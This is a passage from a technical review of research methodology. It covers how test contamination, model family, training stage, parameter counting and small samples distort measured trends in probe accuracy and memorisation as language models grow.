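Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, measured memorisation in 20 models from six families with public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training document and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the share of passages memorised rises with model size, roughly following a power law. Larger models also memorise rarer text. Ordinary prose, the form most test questions take, makes up 5.5% of the memorised passages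 in Pythia-1B and 8.6% in Pythia-12B. But memorisation rates differ up to a hundredfold between families, so size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised.

Much of the effect of size seems to be on how fast models memorise. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), capacity to memorise grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and larger models memorise a given sequence earlier in training, even when the data has no statistical structure to learn. *TRAP* (2026), which kept the training recipe the same across five Pythia sizes, found only a small effect of size on how much the models memorised. Models of every size eventually memorised what they couldn't learn in another way, and the larger ones mostly did so faster. These results are compatible, because size hardly matters when training repeats an item until every model has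 memorised it, but larger models have an advantage when the item occurs only a few times.

Faster memorisation doesn't imply a better grasp of the concept. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), larger Pythia models memorised faster but were slower to extend what they had learned to related categories.

The most direct evidence on test scores comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test into the training data. The larger models gained more from any given number of copies, even though they trained on more text and each copy was therefore a smaller share of it. One copy made up about 0.2% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.02% for the largest.

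When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of the uncontaminated models. They conclude that the gains came from memorisation rather than mathematical ability. This is very likely right, but models this small solve almost none of these problems without help, so a slight improvement in ability would not have shown in the scores.

Contamination doesn't always favour larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh data weakens its effect, and that larger models lose the advantage more readily. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), five copies of a test gave no consistent advantage after pretraining, but further training for the task restored some of the advantage. The gap reached 4% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested. The effect can last much longer with many copies. *Train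 Once, Answer All* (2025) still found a significant advantage from questions repeated 144 times, even after long training without them. Researchers therefore can't correct a size trend with a standard adjustment for contamination, because the direction of contamination's effect depends on the number of copies and on the training that followed.

### Looking for contamination in activations

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test items. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to detect contamination with a probe that separates items the model may have seen from items it has not. But such a probe will use any difference between the two sets. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for this task, separates old Wikipedia text from new, and a classifier with no access to the tested model is right about 86% of the time. A high probe score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence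 of memorisation.

Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's doesn't solve this. In simulations without any contamination, that method raised false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the text classifier had. Braun proposes a more careful procedure:

1. Collect twice as many unseen items as suspect ones. Without the model, nobody should be able to tell the two kinds apart.
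2. Record activations at the end of the question, before the answer. Later activations would also reflect whether the model can answer it.
3. At every layer, train a probe to separate the suspect items from half of the unseen ones.
4. Split the other half of the unseen items into two groups whose wording differs about as much as that of the suspect and unseen items. Train probes to separate these groups, which gives a baseline for each layer.
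5. Subtract the baseline and test whether the remaining accuracy changes with depth in the way memorisation should make it change. Any advantage that is the same at all layers cancels.
6. Repeat the test with shuffled labels to see how large a result chance can produce.

Braun ran this on two Pythia models with text from their training set and from the matching validation set. None of the four comparisons detected anything, as expected for a corpus that the models saw about once. The stronger test used 1.4B models that other researchers had deliberately trained on either 7 or 50 copies of a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. One of four comparisons seemed to detect contamination (p = 0.0075), but it was at 7 copies, and nothing was significant at 50. The baseline in step 4 also varied more between random splits than the result varied by chance. Accounting for this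 raised the p-value to 0.0745.

The method therefore failed to detect contamination in models that had certainly seen the items, so a negative result from it can't show that a test set is clean for a comparison of model sizes. The activations may still contain some trace of exposure, because the probe was linear and could have missed small effects.

### Memorised answers and the performance gap recovered

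Contamination can be more damaging in weak-to-strong experiments. A student that has already memorised the correct answers may produce them despite being trained on its supervisor's flawed labels, regardless of how it represents the concept.

If a supervisor scores 0.70, a student scores 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.90, the PGR is 0.25. If the larger model has memorised a random 20% of the test items and the student keeps those answers, the student's score rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.80 and the ceiling rises to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.92.

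| Memorised items | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 20% in the larger model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 20% in the larger model, but only the ceiling run uses them | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| The same share in both models | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

In the second row, PGR nearly doubles although the student generalises no better from its supervisor's labels. In the last row, the supervisor has memorised the same share as the student, and PGR is unchanged because memorisation shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The distortion comes from differences in memorisation between model sizes, which one would expect when larger models memorise faster.

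Burns and colleagues describe a broader problem, which they call pretraining leakage. Even if a model has never seen the test items, its training data may contain examples of people performing the same task well. They think it highly likely that GPT-4's training data includes questions similar to those in SciQ, a set of science questions that is one of their 22 language datasets. No human text demonstrates superhuman abilities, so people supervising a future superhuman system would not have this help. An ability may be easier to elicit from the student model if the training data demonstrated it, and they warn that their results could be "overly optimistic" for this reason. They suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but they had not tested this.

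"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether a student can outperform its supervisor without leaked task examples in its pretraining data. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for larger vision models pretrained on unlabelled images. The students became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. This shows that weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require leakage, but not how much leakage contributed to the paper's language results.

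The results across their tasks are only partly consistent with leakage. On the public language datasets, PGR rises with student size and is often above 0.5 for the largest students. On OpenAI's private data about which chatbot answers people prefer, it is usually about 0.1. But on chess puzzles from a public website, PGR falls as the student grows. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether leakage explains the results.

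### Items the model can't have seen

Using material from after the model's training cut-off is a simple way to rule out exact copies of training data, but newer text also differs in topic and wording, as Braun found in WikiMIA. A drop in score from old items to new ones could therefore reflect harder or unfamiliar material rather than contamination. A model also can't know a fact that became true after its training ended, so a dataset for truth probes needs new sentences about old facts.

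Researchers can avoid testing whether a model has seen particular facts by using synthetic items whose answers a program can compute. For example, a model that understands numbers can judge one of Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons without having seen that pair, and researchers can generate new comparisons for every study. But these items cover only a narrow kind of truth, and good results on numbers may not carry over to history or medicine.

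For existing tests, researchers can write new items that match the old ones in difficulty. Braun describes GSM1k, a set of 1,000 school arithmetic problems that its creators commissioned to match the widely used GSM8K on how many people solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Memorisation would explain such drops, but so would a slight difference in difficulty. Braun recommends first checking whether a text-only classifier can tell the old and new items apart, because if it can, the match is incomplete.

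A size comparison should test every model on both the old and the new items. If the trend is the same on both, memorised test items are unlikely to have caused it. In weak-to-strong studies, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all need to be tested on the new items, since changing the items for only one of them would by itself change PGR. Benchmark developers can make this comparison much easier by withholding a random part of a new benchmark from publication. The published and withheld items then differ only by chance, whereas items written later to match the published ones may differ in other ways.

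## Differences between model families and training stages

Besides size, models from different families differ in their training data, the amount of training and often their architecture, and any of these differences can make a concept easier or harder to read. A researcher who fits one line through models from many families attributes the effects of all these differences to size.

### Pooled and within-family trends

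Suppose a probe has these accuracies on four models:

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1B | 0.70 |
| A | 7B | 0.69 |
| B | 14B | 0.85 |
| B | 70B | 0.84 |

A line through all four points rises by 0.087 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and the correlation between accuracy and log size is 0.77. Yet within each family the larger model scores slightly lower, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled line rises only because family B's models are larger and also score higher. Their higher scores may be due to better training data.

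A within-family slope avoids it by giving each family its own starting level:

score = a_f + b · log10(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, a_f is the level of family f, and b is the slope that all families share. To estimate b, a researcher subtracts the family averages from each model's score and log size, then fits a line to the differences. In the example, b is −0.013.

Real models can produce the same reversal. The truth results from Wu and Wei, with the CC++ probe and a million labels, give each family its own power law:

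| Family | Number of sizes | Largest size divided by smallest | α | Effect of doubling size on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | × 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | × 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | × 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | × 0.93 |

Fitted error falls with size in both the Qwen3.5 and Ministral-3 families, but comparing only Qwen3.5 at 9B (0.055) with Ministral-3 at 14B (0.081) would suggest that it rises. Qwen3.5 at 9B also has about the same error as Qwen2.5 at 72B (0.058), so the choice of family can matter as much as an eightfold difference in size.

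The slope also varies by task within a family. Gemma-4 has the second-steepest slope on truth, but its exponent on policy violation is 0.04, the lowest of the 30 combinations of task and family. The highest is 0.63. Some of this spread comes from uncertainty, since several families have only a few sizes over a narrow range, but a single exponent for "the effect of model size" would hide most of what Wu and Wei measured.

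A developer's name isn't enough to define a family. With the last-token probe, the older Qwen1.5 has an error of about 0.14 at 4B, while the line for Qwen3.5 gives about 0.08 at that size. A study that combined small Qwen1.5 models with large Qwen3.5 models would therefore overstate the effect of size.

### Resampling whole families

Models from one family tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so 16 related models carry less information about size than 16 unrelated ones would. Standard errors that treat them as independent are usually too small. Resampling by family accounts for this:

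1. From a study with seven families, draw seven at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the models of each family drawn, and fit the slope again.
3. Repeat this many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the slopes.

In the four-model example, half of the draws contain only one family and give a negative slope, while the other half give 0.087. The slopes therefore range from −0.014 to 0.087, so the pooled slope no longer looks reliable.

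Acharya and colleagues report both measures in *Character Information in Language Models*. For the effect of asking a spelling question, in prompts without worked examples, they found these changes in accuracy per tenfold increase in parameters:

| Task | Pooled slope | Within-family slope | Range from resampling families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.053 to 0.159 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.192 | 0.173 | 0.084 to 0.241 |
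| Letter at a given position | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.089 to 0.183 |
| Letter before a given letter | 0.094 | 0.104 | 0.021 to 0.170 |

The pooled and within-family slopes nearly agree, so differences between families didn't create this trend. The within-family slope is based on 14 models, because two of the seven families have only one model each and contribute nothing to it. Six of the 14 are post-trained, and they make up the entire Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. No family mixes base and post-trained models, so the difference between the two types can't affect the within-family slope.

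Resampling doesn't replace the within-family slope. If the families with larger models in a study were nearly always the better ones, most draws would show the same misleading rise, and the range of estimates would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### Two studies with pooled trends

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 base models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained mass-mean probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and tested each probe on sentences with other kinds of error. A probe counted as successful if it clearly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. At the last token, the share of successful probes ranged from 8% on Pythia-14M to 94% on Llama-3.1-8B, and model size explained 59% of the variance between models.

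This figure pools models from different families, and size and family are strongly correlated in the sample. Seven of the eight models below one billion parameters belong to GPT-2 or Pythia, two older families. The five models that Li and Kim single out as strongest come from Llama, Qwen3 and OLMo and have between 3B and 8B parameters, although the study includes models of 12B to 14B. Part of the trend may therefore reflect differences between older and newer training recipes. The nine Pythia models span an almost thousandfold range of sizes, so analyzing them separately would be a good test of the effect of size within one family. Li and Kim also use only the last layer, which could steepen the trend if that layer understates how well models represent grammaticality more in small models than in large ones, as it does for truth in Qwen2.5.

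In the second study, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problems' difficulty ratings and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. They then pooled all the models and fitted a power law relating model size to the distance from a perfect correlation. For competition mathematics, whose ratings come from human results, the exponent was 0.045 and size explained 40% of the variance. For school arithmetic, whose ratings are based on how often language models fail, the exponent was 0.020 and size explained 12%.

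Lugoloobi and Russell list the score of every model, so readers can check the trend within families. If base, instruction-tuned and specialised versions count as separate series, 12 series include more than one size. On competition mathematics, the largest model scores higher than the smallest in 11 of them. The exception is the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which scores 0.839 at 0.5B and 0.833 at 32B. The pooled trend is therefore not just a difference between families, but it is very shallow. Doubling the size reduces the remaining distance by only about 3%. They also report the best combination of layer and token position for each model, so selection optimism could account for some of this small gain.

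### How far pretraining has progressed

The developer of OLMo-3 publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on them with a million truth labels:

| Stage | Error at 7B | Error at 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (10,000 and 15,000 steps) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
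| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

In the released OLMo-3 base models, doubling the size multiplies this probe's error by 0.82. Training the 7B model from its first checkpoint to the released base model lowers the error as much as nearly five doublings of size would. Pretraining after the first stage accounts for about one and a half of those doublings.

Comparing models at different stages can hide the effect of size. The 32B model at the end of its first stage has an error of 0.103, only slightly lower than the released 7B model's 0.111. At matching stages the effect is clear and fairly steady. The 32B model's error is 0.68 times the 7B model's at the end of the first stage, and 0.65 times in the released base models. Matching by the number of training steps wouldn't work as well, because the first stage takes about 1.4 million steps at 7B and 656,000 at 32B.

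For some concepts, the trend with size depends on the training stage. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether probes can read an association introduced in the prompt. Each prompt pairs six names with six tasks, adds distracting words, and then asks for the task that belongs to one name. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. In Pythia, probes on the middle layer of the 160M and 410M models stay near that level throughout pretraining. At 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, probe accuracy climbs during pretraining and ends between 65% and 71%.

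Size matters much more at the end of pretraining than near the start. In the finished models, accuracy jumps between 410M and 1B and then hardly changes up to 6.9B, so a straight line through the five sizes would wrongly show gradual improvement.

The OLMo-2 results show how an incomplete series can mislead. At the last recorded checkpoint, probe accuracy is 2.33 times the random level at 1B, 1.20 times at 7B and 1.58 times at 13B. But the 7B series stops after only 34 billion tokens of training, and a probe reached 0.787 in a separate test of the finished 7B base model. The low value at 7B very likely reflects the early checkpoint. The release doesn't include the code behind the OLMo-2 pretraining results, so outsiders can't check how the researchers chose the layers, and these numbers are weaker evidence than the Pythia ones.

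### Post-training

Wu and Wei compared all seven Qwen2.5 base models with their post-trained Instruct versions, using the last-token probe and 100,000 truth labels. The error on each Instruct model is 0.60 to 0.87 times the error on the base model of the same size. A base model would need 1.7 to 6.6 times as many parameters to improve that much through size alone.

The exponent barely changes, from 0.27 for the base models to 0.30 for the Instruct ones, so comparing only base models or only Instruct models gives almost the same trend, but mixing the two does not. At an exponent of 0.27, doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.83. If post-training multiplies it by a further 0.75 but only the larger model is post-trained, its error seems to be 0.62 times the smaller model's. If only the smaller model is post-trained, the larger model's error appears 11% higher.

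The gain may partly depend on where the last-token probe reads. Post-training teaches a model to begin its answers right after the formatting token that this probe reads, so the model may gather information about truth at that token without representing truth more clearly elsewhere. Wu and Wei ran only this probe on the post-trained models. Running the CC++ probe, which reads every token, on those models would help test this explanation.

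Most of the gain seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. With a million labels, the later steps change OLMo-3's error by at most 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, where probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. But post-training doesn't always help. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B has an error of 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 predicted from the line for the base models, although that prediction is extrapolated from models of at most 9B.

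Post-training can also change the slope. Lugoloobi and Russell's scores for the difficulty of programming problems include several versions of Qwen2.5 at 7B and 32B:

| Version | 7B | 32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.561 | 0.592 | +0.031 |
| General instruction tuning | 0.629 | 0.720 | +0.091 |
| Further tuning for software engineering (OpenHands) | 0.668 | 0.669 | +0.001 |
| Training on code, then instruction tuning (Coder-Instruct) | 0.667 | 0.656 | −0.011 |

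The size trend is strongest after general instruction tuning and disappears in the two specialised versions. The contrast between +0.091 and about zero is probably too large to be noise, though smaller differences in this table could be. In Llama-3.1, instruction tuning matters more than size on this task. The 8B Instruct model scores 0.757, while the 70B base model scores 0.649.

The same training can affect two closely related measurements in opposite ways. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and fitted new probes after every step. Probes for how difficult problems are for humans stayed stable or improved, while probes for how difficult they are for language models declined by up to half in some layers. This is one run on one small model, but it suggests that researchers can't adjust for post-training with a single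 correction factor.

Researchers who compare training stages need to fit a new probe to each one. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo-3 7B model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but when they fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from using an outdated probe.

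### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may represent concepts more clearly than its size would suggest. If the developer distils only the smaller members of a family, the trend within the family becomes flatter. Suppose the probe error would be 0.20 at 1B and 0.12 at 8B without distillation, which gives an exponent of 0.25. If distillation lowers only the 1B model's error, to 0.15, the exponent drops to 0.11. Fitting the slope within each family can't correct this, because the distilled and undistilled models belong to the same family.

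The evidence on the size of this effect is indirect. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on text from its much larger R1 model, and Lugoloobi and Russell tested the resulting models. On programming problems, the difficulty score rose from 0.630 to 0.705 for Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.592 to 0.718 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.624 to 0.718 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each gain is at least as large as the difference between the Qwen2.5-1.5B and 72B base models (0.572 and 0.646). However, ordinary instruction tuning raised the scores of the 32B and Llama models at least as much, so the larger teacher may not be the reason. A cleaner test would compare two small models with the same architecture and data, only one of which learned from a larger model.

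### What counts as size

Even the number of parameters has more than one definition. Wu and Wei count the token embedding table, and the output layer if it is stored separately. The embedding table holds more than a quarter of the parameters in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but both parts together make up about 3% of the 72B model. Leaving them out would widen the size range and lower the truth exponent by about 4%, which is negligible here.

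The definition of parameter count matters much more for Gemma-4. Wu and Wei count about 5 billion parameters in E2B, but the "2B" in its name is Google's count of effective parameters, which leaves out large embedding tables. If the fit used the 2B and 4B in the names of the two smallest Gemma-4 models, the family's truth exponent would fall from 0.335 to roughly 0.21, about the same as that of Qwen2.5. The apparent difference between the two families could therefore be largely due to how parameters are counted.

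Mixture-of-experts models raise another question. They send each token through only some of their parts, so they have both a total and an active number of parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has about 35 billion in total and uses about 3 billion for each token. Wu and Wei compared two such models with the lines for dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) from the same families, again with the last-token probe on truth:

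| Model | Measured error | Dense line at total size | Dense line at active size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

By these lines, the models perform like dense models of about 13B and 15B. They would flatten the trend if plotted by total size as the largest models in a study, and would look unusually good for small models if plotted by active size. The Gemma-4 estimate is more reliable because the dense Qwen3.5 models in the fit only go up to 9B.

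Neither total nor active parameter count works well as a measure of size across families. Wu and Wei tested four mixture-of-experts models with about 3 billion active parameters each, and the models' errors ranged from 0.044 to 0.092. Kimi-Linear, which has the most total parameters (48 billion), had the highest error. Until there is an agreed measure of size for these models, a study can leave them out of the main fit and show them separately at both counts, as Wu and Wei did.

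## Fitting a trend to a few model sizes

Fitting a trend within one model family avoids confusing the effect of size with that of the training recipe, but it leaves few models to fit. A line fits any two models exactly, and three models often fall in the expected order by chance.

### Scores in the expected order

If size had no effect on a score, every ordering of n models would be equally likely, so the chance that the scores rise with every increase in size would be 1/n!. That is 1/6 for three models, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. For the three Llama-2 models in Marks and Tegmark, the order of the scores alone is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

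Testing more concepts on the same few models makes a false trend more likely. With three models and six unrelated concepts, the chance that at least one concept shows a perfect rise is about two in three. Real concepts are related, so agreement between them is also weaker evidence. If the six tasks in each family always moved together, the 30 falling trends that Wu and Wei found would amount to only five independent results, and the chance of all five falling would be 1 in 32. This reading is deliberately harsh because it ignores that Qwen2.5 has seven sizes.

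In Manek's results for evaluation awareness, the trend a researcher finds can depend on which model sizes they test. Of the 15 pairs among the six Qwen2.5 models, the larger model scores higher in seven and lower in eight. A researcher who tested only the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models would see scores rise steadily with size, but one who tested only the 3B, 14B and 32B models would see them fall steadily.

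*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* fitted the earlier power law for evaluation awareness to families with few sizes each, and only Gemma-3 had more than two. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested several Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, but left them out of the fit because of earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data. This removed a large part of the evidence against the trend. Manek later ran two contamination tests on the benchmark, checking whether models could complete its questions from the first 60% of the text and whether its questions were more predictable to them than similar ones. Neither test suggested that Qwen had memorised the benchmark.

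### The range of sizes

Wu and Wei tested how many model sizes are needed to get a stable exponent by refitting their size law to every group of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes, treating each group as a complete family. The table shows the lowest and highest exponent α on the truth dataset for each number of sizes fitted.

| Sizes in the run | Number of runs | Largest size divided by smallest | α, CC++ probe | α, last-token probe |
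|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.3 to 6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.5 to 15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 to 30 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| 6 | 2 | 47 to 66 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| 7 | 1 | 147 | 0.216 | 0.279 |

Fitting the CC++ results with only two model sizes can give exponents as different as 0.57, which means that doubling the size cuts the error by a third, and −0.08, which means that doubling raises it by 6%. Fits to three sizes always get the direction right, but the steepest estimate is nearly three times the shallowest. The exponent becomes stable once the largest model is about ten times the size of the smallest.

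The table makes the exponent look somewhat more settled than it is. Longer runs share most of their models (the two runs of six have five in common), and there are fewer of them, so their results would differ less in any case. A direct calculation avoids this problem. The standard error of the exponent is

SE(α) = s / √( Σ (ln Nᵢ − m)² )

where s is the typical relative distance of a model's error from the line, Nᵢ is the size of model i, and m is the average of the logarithms of the sizes. For truth on Qwen2.5, s is about 10%. These are the standard errors that the same scatter would give for other sets of evenly spaced sizes:

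| Number of sizes | Largest divided by smallest | Standard error of α |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.03 |

The precision of the slope depends far more on the range of model sizes than on the number of models. A third model placed midway between two others on the logarithmic scale doesn't improve the precision, but it is still useful because with only two, you can't estimate how much individual models scatter or check whether the trend is a straight line. If the scatter has to be estimated from the same data, a 95% interval for the slope extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction with three models, 4.3 with four and 2.6 with seven. A line can therefore fit three models well while its slope remains very uncertain.

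A narrow range can also hide a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared two sets of models on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy showed a trend only in the set that covered a wider range of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Wu and Wei used the Qwen2.5 runs to judge whether the other families really have different slopes on truth. With the CC++ probe, the exponents of Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 fall within the range of Qwen2.5 runs of similar width, so these families may not differ from Qwen2.5. The exponents of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are above that range. This is good evidence of a steeper trend for Qwen3.5, but for Gemma-4 the conclusion depends on which parameters one counts.

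### What repeated seeds leave out

Researchers often train a probe several times with different random seeds and report the spread as an error bar. Wu and Wei's seeds determine which labelled examples the probe trains on and, for the CC++ probe, the order of the training batches. To get an interval for the exponent, they resampled each measurement's three seeds with replacement, refitted the law, and repeated this 200 times. For truth on Qwen2.5, 90% of the exponents fell between 0.205 and 0.225.

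This interval describes how much the exponent would change if someone retrained the probes on the same seven language models. It leaves out each model's chance deviation from the family's trend line. The fit has a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 90% interval of about 0.18 to 0.26, four times as wide as the interval from retraining.

The gap is probably largest for general harm, where retraining the probe hardly changes its score. The seed interval for that exponent is only 0.409 to 0.415, even though individual models' errors differ from the fitted line by up to 0.012. For OLMo-3, the seed interval is the only one available, because a line through two models fits both exactly and the scatter around it can't be estimated. Resampling just three seeds also understates the variation between seeds, by about 18% on average.

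Training the same model again from scratch would produce a slightly different model, and probe seeds can't show this variation either. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured it in *PolyPythias* by pretraining Pythia models of five sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters, ten times each. Runs of the same size differed in their starting parameters and in the order of the training data. Probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech and sentiment, gave similar results across runs, and their scores rose with size. For models this small, random variation in pretraining seems unlikely to create such a trend.

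But two of the 50 runs were outliers, with sudden increases in training loss and unusually low accuracy on standard tests. Both were among the ten runs at 410M, the largest size in the series, so someone who had trained a single 410M model would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. Two cases aren't enough to show that large models are less stable. If large models were less stable, the noise would change with size, and the models with the most influence on the slope would also be the least reliable. Nearly all larger families offer just one pretraining run per size, so a researcher can't check whether a surprising score is due to the model's size or to that particular run.

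### Correlations between size and score

Studies with many models often report a correlation R between the score and the logarithm of size. For the 25 models in Li and Kim's grammaticality study, R is about 0.77. An approximate 95% interval comes from a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

tanh( artanh(R) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3) )

For 25 independent models, this gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.89. But these models come from only five families, so the effective number of independent models is smaller, and the interval widens quickly as that number falls.

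| Effective number of models | 95% interval for R = 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| 5 | −0.35 to 0.98 |

The first row is too optimistic, and the last is too pessimistic because it treats all models in a family as interchangeable. Even with 25 models, the relationship between size and probe success could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

A correlation also depends on the range of sizes, so researchers can't use it to compare the strength of trends between studies. For the concept of truth, size explains 94% of the variance in log error across the seven Qwen2.5 models. With the same exponent and scatter, it would explain only about 60% across three models that span a factor of four in size. The slope per tenfold increase in size, with its interval, is easier to compare.

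### Straight in one score and flat in another

AUROC can't exceed 1, so each further gain looks smaller as a probe approaches that limit. According to Wu and Wei's size law for truth, the CC++ probe has these scores at three sizes ten times apart:

| Parameters | AUROC | Error | Separation of true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 0.841 | 0.159 | 1.41 |
| 7B | 0.903 | 0.097 | 1.84 |
| 70B | 0.941 | 0.059 | 2.21 |

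The error falls by 39% at both steps, even though the gain in AUROC shrinks from 0.062 to 0.038, which looks like saturation. The last column converts the AUROC into the distance between the average scores of true and false statements, in standard deviations, assuming that both groups of scores have normal distributions with the same spread. This distance rises by 0.43 and then by 0.37, so its trend is almost straight too. Seven models with a scatter of 10% aren't enough to tell whether the error follows a power law or the separation grows steadily.

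The choice of measurement scale can reverse which of two concepts improves more. Between 0.5B and 72B, the fitted AUROC rises more for truth (by 0.113) than for general harm (by 0.063), but the error falls by a larger factor for general harm (7.8) than for truth (2.9). Truth gains more in the share of example pairs that a probe ranks correctly, while general harm has a larger share of its mistakes eliminated. Both comparisons are valid, so anyone claiming that one concept improves faster with size needs to name the scale.

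For a deployed detector, the relevant score is usually the share of harmful cases it misses when it wrongly flags only a small share of harmless ones. Wu and Wei refitted their laws to the miss rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the CC++ probe on four Qwen2.5 tasks, these fits were typically off by 0.022 to 0.058, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 for the fits to the ordinary error, so the laws seem to describe the miss rate nearly as well.

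Mistakes in the test labels can produce a real ceiling. If a share r of the labels is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores, then

measured error = r + (1 − 2r) · true error

If 2% of the labels are wrong, true errors of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025 are measured as 0.116, 0.068 and 0.044. The true error halves twice, but the measured error falls by 41% and then by 35%. The measured trend flattens even on a logarithmic scale, although the representation keeps improving at the same rate.

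Wu and Wei looked for a limit on how far error can fall by fitting formulas with an extra constant for error that neither model size nor labels can remove. The fitted constant was 0 on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation. Most of the intervals around it are very narrow, but a limit of 0.02 on policy violation or 0.03 on prompt injection remains possible. They also consider the policy violation labels the noisiest of the six tasks.

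Scores can also be stuck at the level of guessing. All five model sizes in van der Wal and colleagues' experiments scored no better than chance on four of the harder tests, including WinoGrande, which tests common sense. The flat trend on those tests means that even 410M parameters were too few, not that size is irrelevant. The power law for probe error also has to fail at small sizes, because below about 3.5 million parameters the truth law predicts an error above 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

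### Apparent jumps

A pass mark can turn a gradual improvement into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the simplest case. A hidden score rises smoothly with model size s, but the benchmark reports only whether it exceeds a threshold τ:

z(s) = a · log(s) + b

A(s) = 1 if z(s) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The reported result A is 0 below a certain model size and 1 from that size on, even though z doesn't change abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this kind of effect explains many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models. For example, suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%.

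Probe studies also use pass marks. Bao and colleagues used a lenient one, under which a rise in AUROC from 0.48 to 0.52 in every topic would have changed the result from no topics passing to all six. Li and Kim required probes to beat those trained on shuffled labels by five points. They also reported average accuracy, which follows a similar pattern across models, so the pass mark alone didn't create their trend.

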